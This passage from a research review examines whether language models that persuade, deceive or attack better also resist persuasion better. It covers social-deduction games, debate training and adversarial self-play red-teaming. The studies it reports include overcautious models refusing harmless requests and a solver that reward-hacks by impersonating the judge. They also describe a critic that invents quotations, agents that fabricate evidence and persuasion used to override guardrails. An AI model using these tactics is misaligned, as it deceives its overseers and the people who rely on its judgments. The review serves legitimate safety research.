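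Each model received one rating for deception, based on its results as an impostor, and another for detection, based on its results as a crewmate. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were much better than the others at deception. Smaller models and models without a reasoning stage were about as good as the reasoning models at detection. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that frontier models were getting better at deception but not at detection.

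The detection rating measures more than detection, which weakens this evidence for separate abilities. Crewmates also win by finishing all their jobs, even if they never identify an impostor, and they can lose because time runs out. A model that works efficiently and suspects nobody can therefore earn a respectable detection rating.

Team size could also explain at least part of the missing improvement. Each game has two impostors and five crewmates, and in the main experiment a model's fellow players were chosen at random. A single model's skill therefore affects the result less when it plays a crewmate, so the detection ratings will lie closer together than the deception ratings even if models differ just as much in both skills.

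Scoring each statement separately avoids these problems. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) did this for the party game Werewolf, in which two secret werewolves try to eliminate the villagers. After every statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged whether it was. Their judgments were right 52% of the time. The werewolves won 70 of 100 games, and the villagers won 10.

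When the listeners did call a statement deceptive, the speaker's own label agreed in 71–73% of cases. Random accusations would have been right 69% of the time, because speakers labelled 69% of all statements deceptive, according to the detailed results. (The abstract gives a different figure, reporting that werewolves were deceptive in 31% of turns.) The speakers' labels are also doubtful. Ordinary villagers, who have no secret role to hide, called 107 of their 150 statements deceptive, apparently because they counted caution and omissions as deception. Agarwal and colleagues show that models struggled to detect deception in this game, but a group average can't show whether the best deceivers were better or worse at detecting it than the others.

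In a third game, described in *AIDG* (Sakhawat, Sadab and Shahriar, 2026), one model tried to extract a secret, such as the last digits of an alarm code, from another model. Six models played 439 games, and the keeper won 87% of them. The ratings for extracting secrets ranged from 1298 to 1444, but those for keeping them all fell between 1626 and 1631, which is too little variation for a correlation between the two to mean much.

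The keepers may have been less similar than they appeared. Sakhawat and colleagues averaged each model's ratings over two versions of the game, one with free conversation and one in which the keeper could answer only "yes", "no" or "maybe". The keepers' ranking in one version was the exact reverse of their ranking in the other, so averaging could have cancelled out real differences. In the version with restricted answers, 41% of games ended because the model looking for the secret broke a rule against guessing directly, and the keeper got credit for a defence it hadn't needed to make.

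### General ability as a common cause

The correlations between persuading and resisting, with approximate 95% intervals, are:

| Study | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakhawat and Sadab | 8 | 0.33 | −0.49 to 0.84 |
| *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* | 9 | −0.22 | −0.77 to 0.52 |
| Robinson and colleagues, all advice | 5 | 0.87 | −0.04 to 0.99 |
| Robinson and colleagues, bad advice only | 5 | 0.30 | −0.79 to 0.93 |
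| Sadab and colleagues | 15 | 0.14 | −0.40 to 0.61 |

All five intervals include every correlation between 0 and 0.5, so the studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. An average of these figures would have no clear meaning, because the scores measure different things and the last study used the same game as the first.

Even a precise positive correlation could just reflect general ability, with more capable models doing better at both persuading and resisting. Mixtral and Qwen3's poor results in *AREG* may be an example. Compliance could push the correlation the other way, so two strong influences might cancel out and leave it near zero.

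Researchers can remove the influence of general ability with a partial correlation. Write *r*(P,R) for the correlation between persuading and resisting, and *r*(P,G) and *r*(R,G) for the correlation of each with general ability. Then

partial correlation = (r(P,R) − r(P,G) × r(R,G)) / √((1 − r(P,G)²) × (1 − r(R,G)²))

If general ability correlated at 0.7 with both persuading and resisting, it would by itself produce a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 between them. Controlling for general ability would change the rank correlation in *AREG* from 0.33 to −0.31, and the Pearson correlation from the same games from 0.63 to 0.27. The direction of the relationship would therefore depend on which coefficient a researcher used.

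Sakhawat and Sadab found no significant relationship between their ratings and either a model's price or its context window, the amount of text it can read at once. Neither is a good measure of ability, since a company can sell a capable model cheaply and a weak model can have a long context window. Correcting properly for ability requires scores from tests that don't involve persuasion, such as tests of mathematics, programming and factual knowledge.

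The Sokoban study comes closest to providing such a score, because each model also played without advice. The share of puzzles a model solves alone has a rank correlation of 0.67 with persuasion and 0.30 with vigilance. Controlling for this share raises the correlation between persuasion and vigilance from 0.87 to 0.95, so skill at the puzzle doesn't explain why they go together. But with only five models, the interval around 0.95 runs from −0.17 to almost 1. Sokoban is also a narrow measure of capability. Grok 4 Fast scores more than three times as high as Claude Sonnet 4, which probably overstates the difference in their general ability.

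A study would need about 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5, and about 86 to detect one of 0.3. In practice it would need more, because these figures assume that the models are independent. Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, for example, come from the same company and probably share much of their training, so they don't count as two separate pieces of evidence.

The ratings would also have to be reliable, since random errors in either score usually pull a correlation towards zero. A researcher can check this by splitting the games in half and comparing how the models rank in each half. If models' resistance scores in one half don't predict their resistance scores in the other, their persuasiveness scores are unlikely to predict them either.

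Comparing models of different sizes from one family removes some differences in training, but not differences in general ability. The thesis compared four Qwen models with 1.8 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models were hardly more persuasive than smaller ones, but resistance varied greatly with size. As listeners, the 7-billion model changed its answers most, and the 14-billion model barely changed them at all. However, the measure still can't distinguish persuasion from drift.

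## Does training a model to debate improve its own judgment?

Only a training experiment can show whether becoming a better persuader makes a model harder to mislead. Debate training seems the most likely kind to have this effect, because an opponent attacks whatever the debater writes.

Most research on debate is about improving the judge's judgment rather than the debaters'. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. A judge who can't check an answer alone may still recognize which of two debaters has the better case. The proposal works if the judge becomes more accurate, even if the debaters remain just as easy to mislead.

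### How debate training works

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained the small open model Llama-3-8B to debate questions about short stories, such as whether a family is travelling through space as missionaries or to make money. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. After learning from transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, the model practised against itself:

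1. Two copies of the model get the same question and opposite answers to defend, one right and one wrong.
2. Each copy writes an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings.
3. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, reads the four speeches and gives its confidence in each answer.
4. At each turn of the side in training, the program generates two alternative speeches and plays the debate out from both. A speech's score is the judge's average final confidence in that side.
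5. Training makes the speech with the higher score more probable.

For two speeches with scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the formula for how strongly the model should prefer A is

target preference for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (r(A) − r(B))))

If the judge ends up 70% confident after speech A and 50% confident after speech B, training moves the model's relative probabilities for the two speeches towards a target of 80%.

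This procedure doesn't reward the model for working out which answer is right. In each debate, one copy defends the wrong answer, and its speeches earn credit in the same way as the other copy's.

Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues unopposed for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. A consultant can win with a claim that an opponent would have exposed.

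### More accurate verdicts from an outside judge

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of reading task but didn't train their debaters. To make a model more persuasive, they had it write up to 16 versions of an argument and kept the one that another model rated most convincing. With the strongest debaters and consultants, judges chose the right one of two answers this often:

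| Judge | Without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Debaters were more convincing when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive. Choosing the most convincing arguments helped consultants more when they argued for the wrong answer.

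Arnesen and colleagues found that debate training also helps the judge. Their model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training made consultants more convincing too, but it didn't make the judge more accurate with them. The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story, while the trained consultant mostly repeated its earlier quotations. GPT-4o, used as a second judge, ranked the debaters almost exactly as the original judge did (a correlation of 0.98) but agreed much less about the consultants (0.51), which suggests that the consultants had learned what worked on the original judge in particular.

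Neither study's main experiments tested the debaters' resistance to arguments. Khan and colleagues never changed their debaters' weights, so they couldn't have found an effect of training. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters but always used a separate model as the judge.

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4-Turbo was the most persuasive debater and also the most accurate of the three models compared as judges of debates. Yet according to Arnesen and colleagues, it agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. With an accuracy of 54%, a 90% agreement rate would mean that it accepted about 94% of the cases for right answers and 86% of those for wrong ones. It hadn't read the story, so it had little to check the claims against, but it could have been far less trusting. Hearing from an opponent as well raised its accuracy without any change to the model.

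### What a debater learns from an opponent

On the protective view, an opponent matters because it makes weak arguments risky. A debater that invents a statistic loses if the opponent exposes it, so it must learn to anticipate rebuttals to keep winning.

Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that rebuttals decided their debates. They compared four ways of presenting arguments to the judge:

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
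|---|---|
| One consultant's case | 68% |
| A case for each answer, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Both cases together, written without sight of each other | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the gain came from having both cases to compare. Letting the debaters reply to each other added at most two points, and debates with only opening speeches produced verdicts as accurate as those with replies. Either the debaters refuted each other poorly or the judge paid little attention to the refutations. In both cases, the debaters would have little reason to learn to anticipate objections.

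In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind gave the opponent more influence. They trained one Gemini model as both a solver of competition mathematics problems and a critic of the solutions. A weaker Gemini model judged whether each solution was correct. If a share *r* of its votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of *r* and the critic received 1 − *r*.

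When the solver trained without a critic, it learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or another participant. These tricks did not appear in the late stages of training with a critic. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when training used the true answers. Critics that didn't learn along with the solver brought no such improvement in preliminary tests. An opponent can therefore stop a persuader from relying on its crudest tricks. But the higher accuracy doesn't show that arguing improved the model's judgment, because the solver also had a more reliable reward to learn from.

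The critic learned less useful habits. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. Some of its objections identified steps the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. With an even weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solver's work. Before the researchers limited the length of its critiques, it won almost every debate by writing long ones.

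Like a persuadee, the critic reads an argument and responds to it. A critic that objects to every solution is never persuaded, but its objections don't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. The debate-trained model might still be able to tell them apart, but Kenton and colleagues didn't test it as a judge.

The critic was trained separately, using the true answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for labeling them correct or incorrect, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or slow to change its verdict. The model could learn to judge the solutions, but the debate reward gave it no incentive to report its judgment honestly.

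Whether a model learns anything useful from an opponent also depends on the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, add that the judge must also be capable enough. Some of the judges that gained nothing summarized the critic's reasoning without engaging with it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that small errors in a judge's feedback can disproportionately harm learning, and that cooperating debaters can sometimes teach more than opposing ones.

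Debating can also give a model practice at refusing to change its mind. The instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) forbid debaters to concede or abandon their assigned statement. A model trained under such a rule might become harder to mislead only because it had become stubborn. This is more likely because models already tend to grow more confident during a debate.

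### Rewarding speaking and listening separately

Researchers can reward arguing and judgment separately to test whether one improves the other. Sarkar, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using RWKV, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. They trained it on a simplified version of *Among Us*, in which four crewmates try to identify one impostor.

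For listening, the game asked each crewmate between messages who the impostor was, and training made the right name more probable. For speaking, a crewmate earned a reward according to how its message changed the crew's beliefs:

speaking reward = B(after) − B(before)

Here *B* is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to the real impostor. Suppose three crewmates put those probabilities at 20%, 30% and 40%, and a message raises them to 50%, 40% and 50%. The sum rises from 0.9 to 1.4, so the speaker earns 0.5. The researchers combined these two kinds of training with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded crewmates for winning and for completing their jobs:

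| Rewards | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Won less than 20% of games, as did a model more than four times as large |
| Winning | Won clearly more often, but was poor at identifying the impostor |
| Listening | Identified the impostor well, but didn't know how to act or what to discuss |
| Winning and listening | Won far more often than with the reward for winning alone |
| Winning, listening and speaking | Won slightly more often again, and twice as often as with the reward for winning alone |

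Even a model that had already learned to listen soon lost that ability when it was trained further with only the reward for winning, and it voted for every player with equal probability. A team can win despite one member's wrong vote or lose despite a right one, so the reward carried little information about how well the model listened. The model also learned little about speaking from this reward, so the result is poor evidence that persuading harms judgment. It does show that practice in a game of argument can leave a model worse at judging what others say.

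The model trained to win and to listen often told others whom it suspected, although it received no direct reward for its messages. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that training a model to listen also improves how it speaks. That is plausible, since a crewmate that knows who the impostor is has something useful to say. But better voting also wins games, so the win rates don't measure the improvement in speaking alone.

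Sarkar and colleagues didn't include a model rewarded for speaking but not for listening, which would have shown whether learning to persuade improves judgment. They did train impostors to move the crew's beliefs away from the truth, over several rounds in which each side adapted to the other, though the crew still won between 51% and 56% of games. They could have run a similar test by having these impostors play as crewmates and using their votes to check whether practice at misleading others had made them harder to mislead.

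The crewmates' behavior hints that learning to argue might not have improved their judgment. They often made up evidence to get the impostor voted out, yet those who hadn't seen the murder tended to support other players' accusations, which sometimes helped the impostor. Being able to fabricate evidence evidently didn't make them reliably suspicious of it in others. These were very small models, though, and a more capable one might recognize that other players could be fabricating evidence too.

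### Practice at weighing conflicting arguments

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, trained models to use the arguments they read rather than to persuade with their own. A model first solved a mathematics problem eight times. It then read two of those solutions, often with different answers, and gave a final answer. The reward was +1 if that answer was correct and −1 if it wasn't, regardless of which solution had been more persuasive.

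Their analysis represents a model's beliefs as points divided among the possible answers. Suppose the right answer has 6 of 10 points, a belief of 60%. The model hears from five others who on average hold the same view, which adds 3 points for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. Its belief is still 60%. It then examines the arguments and adds 5 more points of its own. If it divides these in the same 3-to-2 proportion, nothing changes, but if it gives 4 to the right answer, its belief rises to 13/20, or 65%. In general,

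expected change in belief = δ / (old points + new points)

where δ is the number of points that the model's examination gives the right answer beyond what its existing belief would have given it. In this example δ is 1, and the change is 1/20. Exchanging arguments improves the model's expected belief only if it can tell which arguments are better, so δ plays a role similar to discernment.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with training on the problems alone. These are the results for Qwen3-8B-Base, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems:

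| Training | One model alone | Five copies, majority vote | Five copies after reading one another's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems | 52.7% | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Solving problems and weighing solutions | 56.3% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Reading other solutions raised accuracy by 4.9 points for the models trained to weigh solutions, but slightly lowered it for the models trained only to solve problems. Training to weigh solutions also improved the answers a model gave alone. Part of that improvement may come from extra practice, since the model answered each training problem several more times. The solutions were also honest attempts, which differ from arguments written to mislead even when they contain mistakes.

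*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found a similar benefit in four small models. After training on debates between copies of themselves, the models were more accurate even in their first answers, before reading any other answers.

Knowing more right answers doesn't necessarily make a model better at arguing. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the answers to a test raised its accuracy from 50% to 82%. But the fine-tuned model won only 46% of its debates against the original. Against the much stronger DeepSeek V3, its success rate when questioning the other side's answer fell from 12% to 6%. The researchers think it had memorized the answers without understanding them better.

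### Which predictions survive

On the protective view, training a model to win debates should make it a better judge of arguments. Kenton and colleagues' results support one step in that reasoning, because having an opponent stopped their solver from using some bad arguments. But training their critic to win taught it to object whether or not the solution was correct, which counts against the idea that better judgment follows automatically. The prediction may still hold where the judge reliably rewards sound objections and the critic can win by admitting there are none.

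If arguing weakens resistance, debate-trained models should accept more misleading arguments. The experiments described here don't show whether they do. Training a model to defend whichever side it is assigned could make it more compliant, as the compliance explanation suggests, but forbidding it to concede could make it less compliant.

On the separate-abilities view, a model should learn whichever skill its reward requires, arguing or judging, and gain little in the other. This view fits the evidence best, but the two skills are probably not completely independent, since learning to listen seems to have improved what Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates said. There is more evidence that training a model to judge helps it argue than that training it to argue helps it judge.

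A direct test would take four copies of a model and reward one for persuading, one for judging, one for both and one for neither. All four would then judge sound and misleading arguments on questions they hadn't debated. If learning to persuade improves judgment, the copy rewarded only for persuading should have a higher d′ than the copy rewarded for neither. If it has only become less likely to accept any argument, c will rise and d′ won't.

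## Does learning to attack teach a model to defend?

AI safety researchers have come closest to running such a test, because they train models both to attack and to withstand attacks. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else exploits them. With language models, the attacker usually tries to talk a model into doing something its developers trained it to refuse, such as planning a fraud. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that work. In adversarial training, developers train a model on attacks paired with the responses it should have given.

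Granting a harmful request differs from accepting a false claim, though both involve giving in to text written to change the model's response. Safety tests have an advantage over most persuasion tests because they often include harmless requests that look harmful. They can therefore show whether a model has learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones or only to refuse more often.

### Three ways to train the same model

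A clean test would start with identical copies of a model. One copy would train only to attack, another only to defend, and a third would do both with a single set of weights. Afterwards, all three would face the same mixture of harmful and innocuous requests, as would an untrained copy. The three views predict these changes in discernment (d′):

| View | Attack only | Defence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
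| Skill at arguing protects | Rises | Rises | Rises more than with defence alone |
| Skill at arguing weakens resistance | Falls | Rises | Rises less than with defence alone |
| The abilities are separate | No change | Rises | Rises as much as with defence alone |

The attack-only copy gives the clearest evidence because it never practises defending. If the compliance explanation is right, its d′ might stay the same while c falls, because learning to write any attack on request may make a model more willing to grant requests in general.

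The results for the copy that trains in both roles are harder to interpret, because its attacks improve during training and it therefore defends against harder attacks than a copy that trains on a fixed collection. To find out whether making the attacks helped it defend, researchers would have to record those attacks and train the defence-only copy on them in the same order.

### Trained persuaders that nobody tested as listeners

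Several teams have trained models only to persuade. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) starts from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how a persuader can gain by choosing what a listener learns. Suppose a buyer thinks a machine has a 30% chance of working and will buy it only if the chance is at least 50%. The seller has to report test results honestly but can choose the test. If the test passes every working machine and three in seven faulty ones, 60% of machines pass, and half of those work. A pass therefore raises the buyer's estimate to 50%, and the seller makes a sale 60% of the time, compared with 30% for a perfect test. The buyer has made no mistake in reasoning. A model that learned this principle as a persuader could use it as a listener by checking how the seller chose the test.

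Cheng and You used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.2-3B, rewarding it for moving a larger Llama model towards a claim on a seven-point scale. With one of the two algorithms they tried, the smaller model's average gain in three-round conversations rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. Against two listeners it hadn't trained with, the gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67 (Mistral-7B) and from 0.80 to 0.86 (Qwen2.5-7B). The listener's weights stayed fixed, and Cheng and You never tested the trained persuader as a listener.

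Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, measured how well language models persuade people. They fine-tuned a version of Llama-3.1-8B on conspiracy websites, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had persuaded people more than the other. 835 Americans read texts about ten political issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico. Texts by the model trained only on conspiracy websites moved readers by 0.103 points on average, and texts by the model also trained on persuasive arguments moved them by 0.178, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. The last stage raised the average only to 0.185. Texts by GPT-4 had no more effect than neutral ones. Dalmiere and colleagues didn't test how well the models resisted arguments, although they had saved a version from each stage and could have given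 all three the same misleading arguments.

The only result so far that fits the attack-only condition and also tests the model as a listener therefore comes from Sadab and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on persuasive dialogues. The model became far easier to persuade to give up its money, but that may be because its training dialogues lacked refusals.

What a persuader learns also depends on the model it trains against. *PsychJail* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train persuaders against different models, and their success rates on other models ranged from 57% to 85%. The persuader that did worst on other models had the highest success rate against the model it trained on, because it relied on tactics that worked on few others. Such a persuader has learned one model's weaknesses, and knowing them would protect it only if it had the same weaknesses.

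Other training may teach something more general. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly probes what the listener believes during a conversation and rewards the persuader for progress. The trained persuader learned to find out what was holding the listener back before arguing, which the reasoning model o3 rarely did when only told to persuade. The trained persuader also did well with unfamiliar listeners. A model that has learned to look for the weak point in someone else's position might also be able to look for one in its own, but confirming this would take a separate test.

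### One model as attacker and defender

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained models under all three conditions. In their self-play method, a single model plays both roles:

1. The attacker receives a plain request, either harmful or innocuous, and rewrites it. It tries to disguise a harmful request and to make an innocuous one look suspicious.
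2. The defender responds to the rewritten request. Both players can reason privately before they write.
3. A separate model judges whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the defender refused.
4. The defender earns points for harmless responses, for refusing harmful requests and for answering innocuous ones. The attacker earns points when the defender fails, and for preserving the original intent of the request.

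The attacker can therefore win by provoking an unnecessary refusal, so a defender can't succeed by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the defender in a simplified version of the game is safe at equilibrium, the point at which neither player can do better by changing strategy. For example, an unsafe response might score −1 and a refusal 0. If some request drew an unsafe response, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender would always score −1. But the defender could score 0 by refusing everything, so the game would not be at equilibrium. The proof holds even when the attacker and defender are separate models, so it gives no reason to think that making attacks teaches a model to defend. Real training may also stop well before equilibrium.

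In the experiments, self-play made models more resistant to attack than training in defence alone. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B on one collection of disguised requests. The last two columns give d′ and c, counting harmful responses as mistaken acceptances and answers to innocuous requests as correct acceptances. Self-play and defence-only training can both make a model worse at ordinary conversation, so Liu and colleagues also trained versions with conversation examples mixed in.

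| Training | Harmful responses to harmful requests | Innocuous requests answered | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 99.2% | 1.76 | −1.53 |
| Defence only | 51.4% | 98.3% | 2.08 | −1.08 |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 2.30 | −0.54 |
| Defence only, with conversation | 50.5% | 98.8% | 2.24 | −1.13 |
| Self-play, with conversation | 37.2% | 96.9% | 2.19 | −0.77 |

Self-play nearly halved the rate of harmful responses compared with defence-only training, but most of the reduction came from greater caution. Without the conversation examples, d′ was 0.22 higher after self-play, and with them it was slightly lower. Self-play also made the other four models more cautious than defence-only training did. Without the conversation examples, d′ was higher after self-play in all five models, by 0.06 to 0.26. With them, it was higher in two and lower in three. Such small differences mean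 little when a model answers nearly all innocuous requests, because a handful of extra refusals can noticeably change d′.

The method was much less successful when the models couldn't reason privately. Llama-3.1-8B then gave harmful responses to only 2% of the harmful requests, but it answered just 53% of the innocuous ones. Its d′ was 2.05, almost the same as the 2.06 it reached with defence-only training. A test with only harmful requests would have ranked this version as the best defender.

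The remaining improvement in discernment may not come from making attacks. Self-play gave the defender 50% more training examples, and the extra ones were newly disguised requests. The defence-only models appear to have trained on the plain requests, so they had less practice with the kind of request in the test. That could explain their worse results even if the self-play model learned nothing from attacking.

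Liu and colleagues studied how their attack-only models attacked, but not how well they resisted attacks. Training against a fixed defender made these models repetitive, and 86% of their attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Running the study's existing safety tests on the attack-only models could have settled whether attack training had changed their own resistance.

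The tendency to refuse did carry over between the roles. As attacker, the self-trained Llama-3.1-8B refused to rewrite about 25% of requests, whereas the Qwen models almost never refused. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Llama's strong tendency to refuse, which they say spread to the attacker's role through the shared weights. The compliance explanation predicts this kind of carryover, which can happen without any change in the model's understanding of attacks.

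*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) examines the shared weights directly. For each game, it computes how training would change the weights to improve the attacker, *g*(A), and how it would change them to improve the defender, *g*(D). These changes are called gradients, and each is a long list of numbers. A small training step of size η in the attacker's favour changes the defender's expected reward by approximately

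η × (g(A) · g(D))

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The product came out negative when both roles used the same weights, so improving the attacker tended to undo what the defender had learned. Giving each role its own set of adjustable weights prevented the conflict.

This seems to support the view that learning to attack weakens resistance, but the game itself may create much of the conflict. One role's reward is the other's loss, so if writing an attack and writing a response depend on some of the same weights, training will often push those weights in opposite directions. The measurement also covers only single training steps, so it doesn't show that long training in attack makes a model worse at defending. Liu and colleagues' defenders improved despite sharing their weights with an attacker.

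### Making attacks or just seeing them

A model gains nothing from playing the attacker if it can learn to defend just as well against another model's attacks. In *MAGIC* (2026), the attacker and the defender started from different models and had separate weights, and the defender still learned to resist attacks. Harmful responses were also rare in a version where the attacker stopped learning and only the defender trained. That defender's remaining weakness was refusing harmless requests that looked like attacks, though this training reduced the problem. Fine-tuning the attacker on examples before the game made its requests stronger and more varied, which kept the defender from winning by refusing everything.

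The quality of the attacks seems to matter a lot. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) found that the defender was safer when its opponent had practised simpler attacks before the two trained together. When the opponent had not practised, attacks succeeded much more often on two tests, while the defender's willingness to answer harmless requests hardly changed. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) found that attackers become stronger when they train against several defenders instead of one. In both cases, a more skilled attacker can help by giving the defender better examples, even if the defender never writes an attack.

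A model trained to resist one attack doesn't always resist unfamiliar ones. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), models trained on a strong attack also resisted a weaker one. Training on a weak attack helped small models somewhat, reducing the strong attack's success rate from over 95% to below 75%, but it protected larger models much less. These attacks used strings of characters found by computer search, and such strings have little in common with arguments.

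Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, applied adversarial training to persuasion itself. GPT-4o wrote misleading arguments against correct answers to yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hate speech, and presented them over four rounds. The researchers then fine-tuned each of six models on 400 cases in which a model had given up a correct answer, training it to identify the rhetorical tactics and keep its answer. For comparison, they also simply instructed the original models to keep correct answers in the face of persuasive arguments. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model resisted:

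| Model | Untreated | Instruction only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |

Three models gained a lot from fine-tuning, and the other three gained almost nothing. Even for the three that gained, a one-line instruction achieved most of the improvement, so they could already resist many of these arguments if told to. This fits the protective view's claim that a model may have useful knowledge and fail to apply it. It fits greater stubbornness just as well, because the instruction told the models to keep their answers, and Huang and colleagues never tried arguing for the right answer when a model had given a wrong one.

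The measure also slightly overstates resistance. It counts only changes from a right answer to a wrong one as failures, so a question that the model gets wrong from the start counts as resistance. After fine-tuning, Mistral-7B initially answered about 8% of the questions wrongly, which could account for up to 8 of its 79.3 points.

The Llama models may have failed because of how they were trained. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, but they fine-tuned the other models with a technique that adjusts only a small number of added weights. Tan and colleagues succeeded with a different method on a related model, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it to prefer good responses over bad ones, including responses to valid corrections, which raised its accuracy under misleading persuasion about safety from 4% to 77%.

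Huang and colleagues found that asking a model how confident it was lowered its resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, and models tended to give in sooner. They had expected the opposite, because people who reflect on their attitudes often hold them more firmly. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by almost 19 percentage points on average, although Mistral-7B and the smallest Llama mostly became more resistant. Before a model changed its answer, its stated confidence had usually fallen from round to round. The researchers suggest that having a model put a number on its confidence may bring out doubts that would otherwise have had no effect, or that the extra task may interfere with keeping the answer.

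The request for confidence also undid much of the benefit of fine-tuning for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B. After fine-tuning, Mistral's resistance fell from 79.3% without the request to 51.2% with it, and Qwen's fell from 63.1% to 33.9%. GPT-4o-mini's stayed at almost 99%. Mistral and Qwen had trained on examples with and without the request, so the format wasn't new to them. Since a small change in the question removed so much of the protection, these two models probably hadn't learned a general ability to recognize misleading arguments.

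### Capable attackers and capable targets

Across existing models, those that are better at attacking also tend to be better at resisting attacks. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs with four methods that imitate human red-teamers. They measured each model's general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. More capable models succeeded more often as attackers and usually resisted attacks better as targets. Attack success fell quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker.

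The researchers expressed the difference between an attacker with score *a* and a target with score *t* as a capability gap:

gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

For the typical target, the attack success rate *s* then follows

ln(s / (1 − s)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

An attacker that scores 62% on MMLU-Pro is predicted to succeed on about 31% of harmful requests against a target with the same score, counting the best of up to 25 attempts. The predicted rate is 68% against a target that scores 40% and 9% against one that scores 80%. If attackers and targets improve together, the gap between them stays the same, and so does the predicted success rate.

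The protective view predicts this pattern, but general ability alone would also produce it, since the same test score predicts both attack and defence. The study can't show transfer between the roles within a model, because Panfilov and colleagues removed the attackers' safety training before the tests, so a model attacked and defended with different weights.

Defence can improve separately. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their general capability would predict, probably because Meta had trained them heavily to refuse. Panfilov and colleagues note that some of these models also refused innocuous requests, so they may again just have been more cautious. Attack success correlated most closely with MMLU-Pro scores in subjects such as psychology, and less with scores in science and engineering. The researchers suspect that good attackers draw on an understanding of people,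 which is plausible but hard to establish because capable models score higher on nearly everything.

Capability doesn't protect models from every kind of pressure. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the larger Qwen model gave up correct answers more often than the one a tenth its size. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026) tested newer models by having them try to persuade each other to write persuasive essays against the scientific consensus. Anthropic's Opus had written one by the fifth turn in 51% of conversations, compared with 24% for Qwen3.5 and 11% for Grok. Writing such an essay doesn't mean accepting its conclusion, and developers may disagree about whether a model should refuse. The differences could therefore reflect each company's policy more than the models' ability to recognize a bad argument.

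### Whether manipulative text has wider effects

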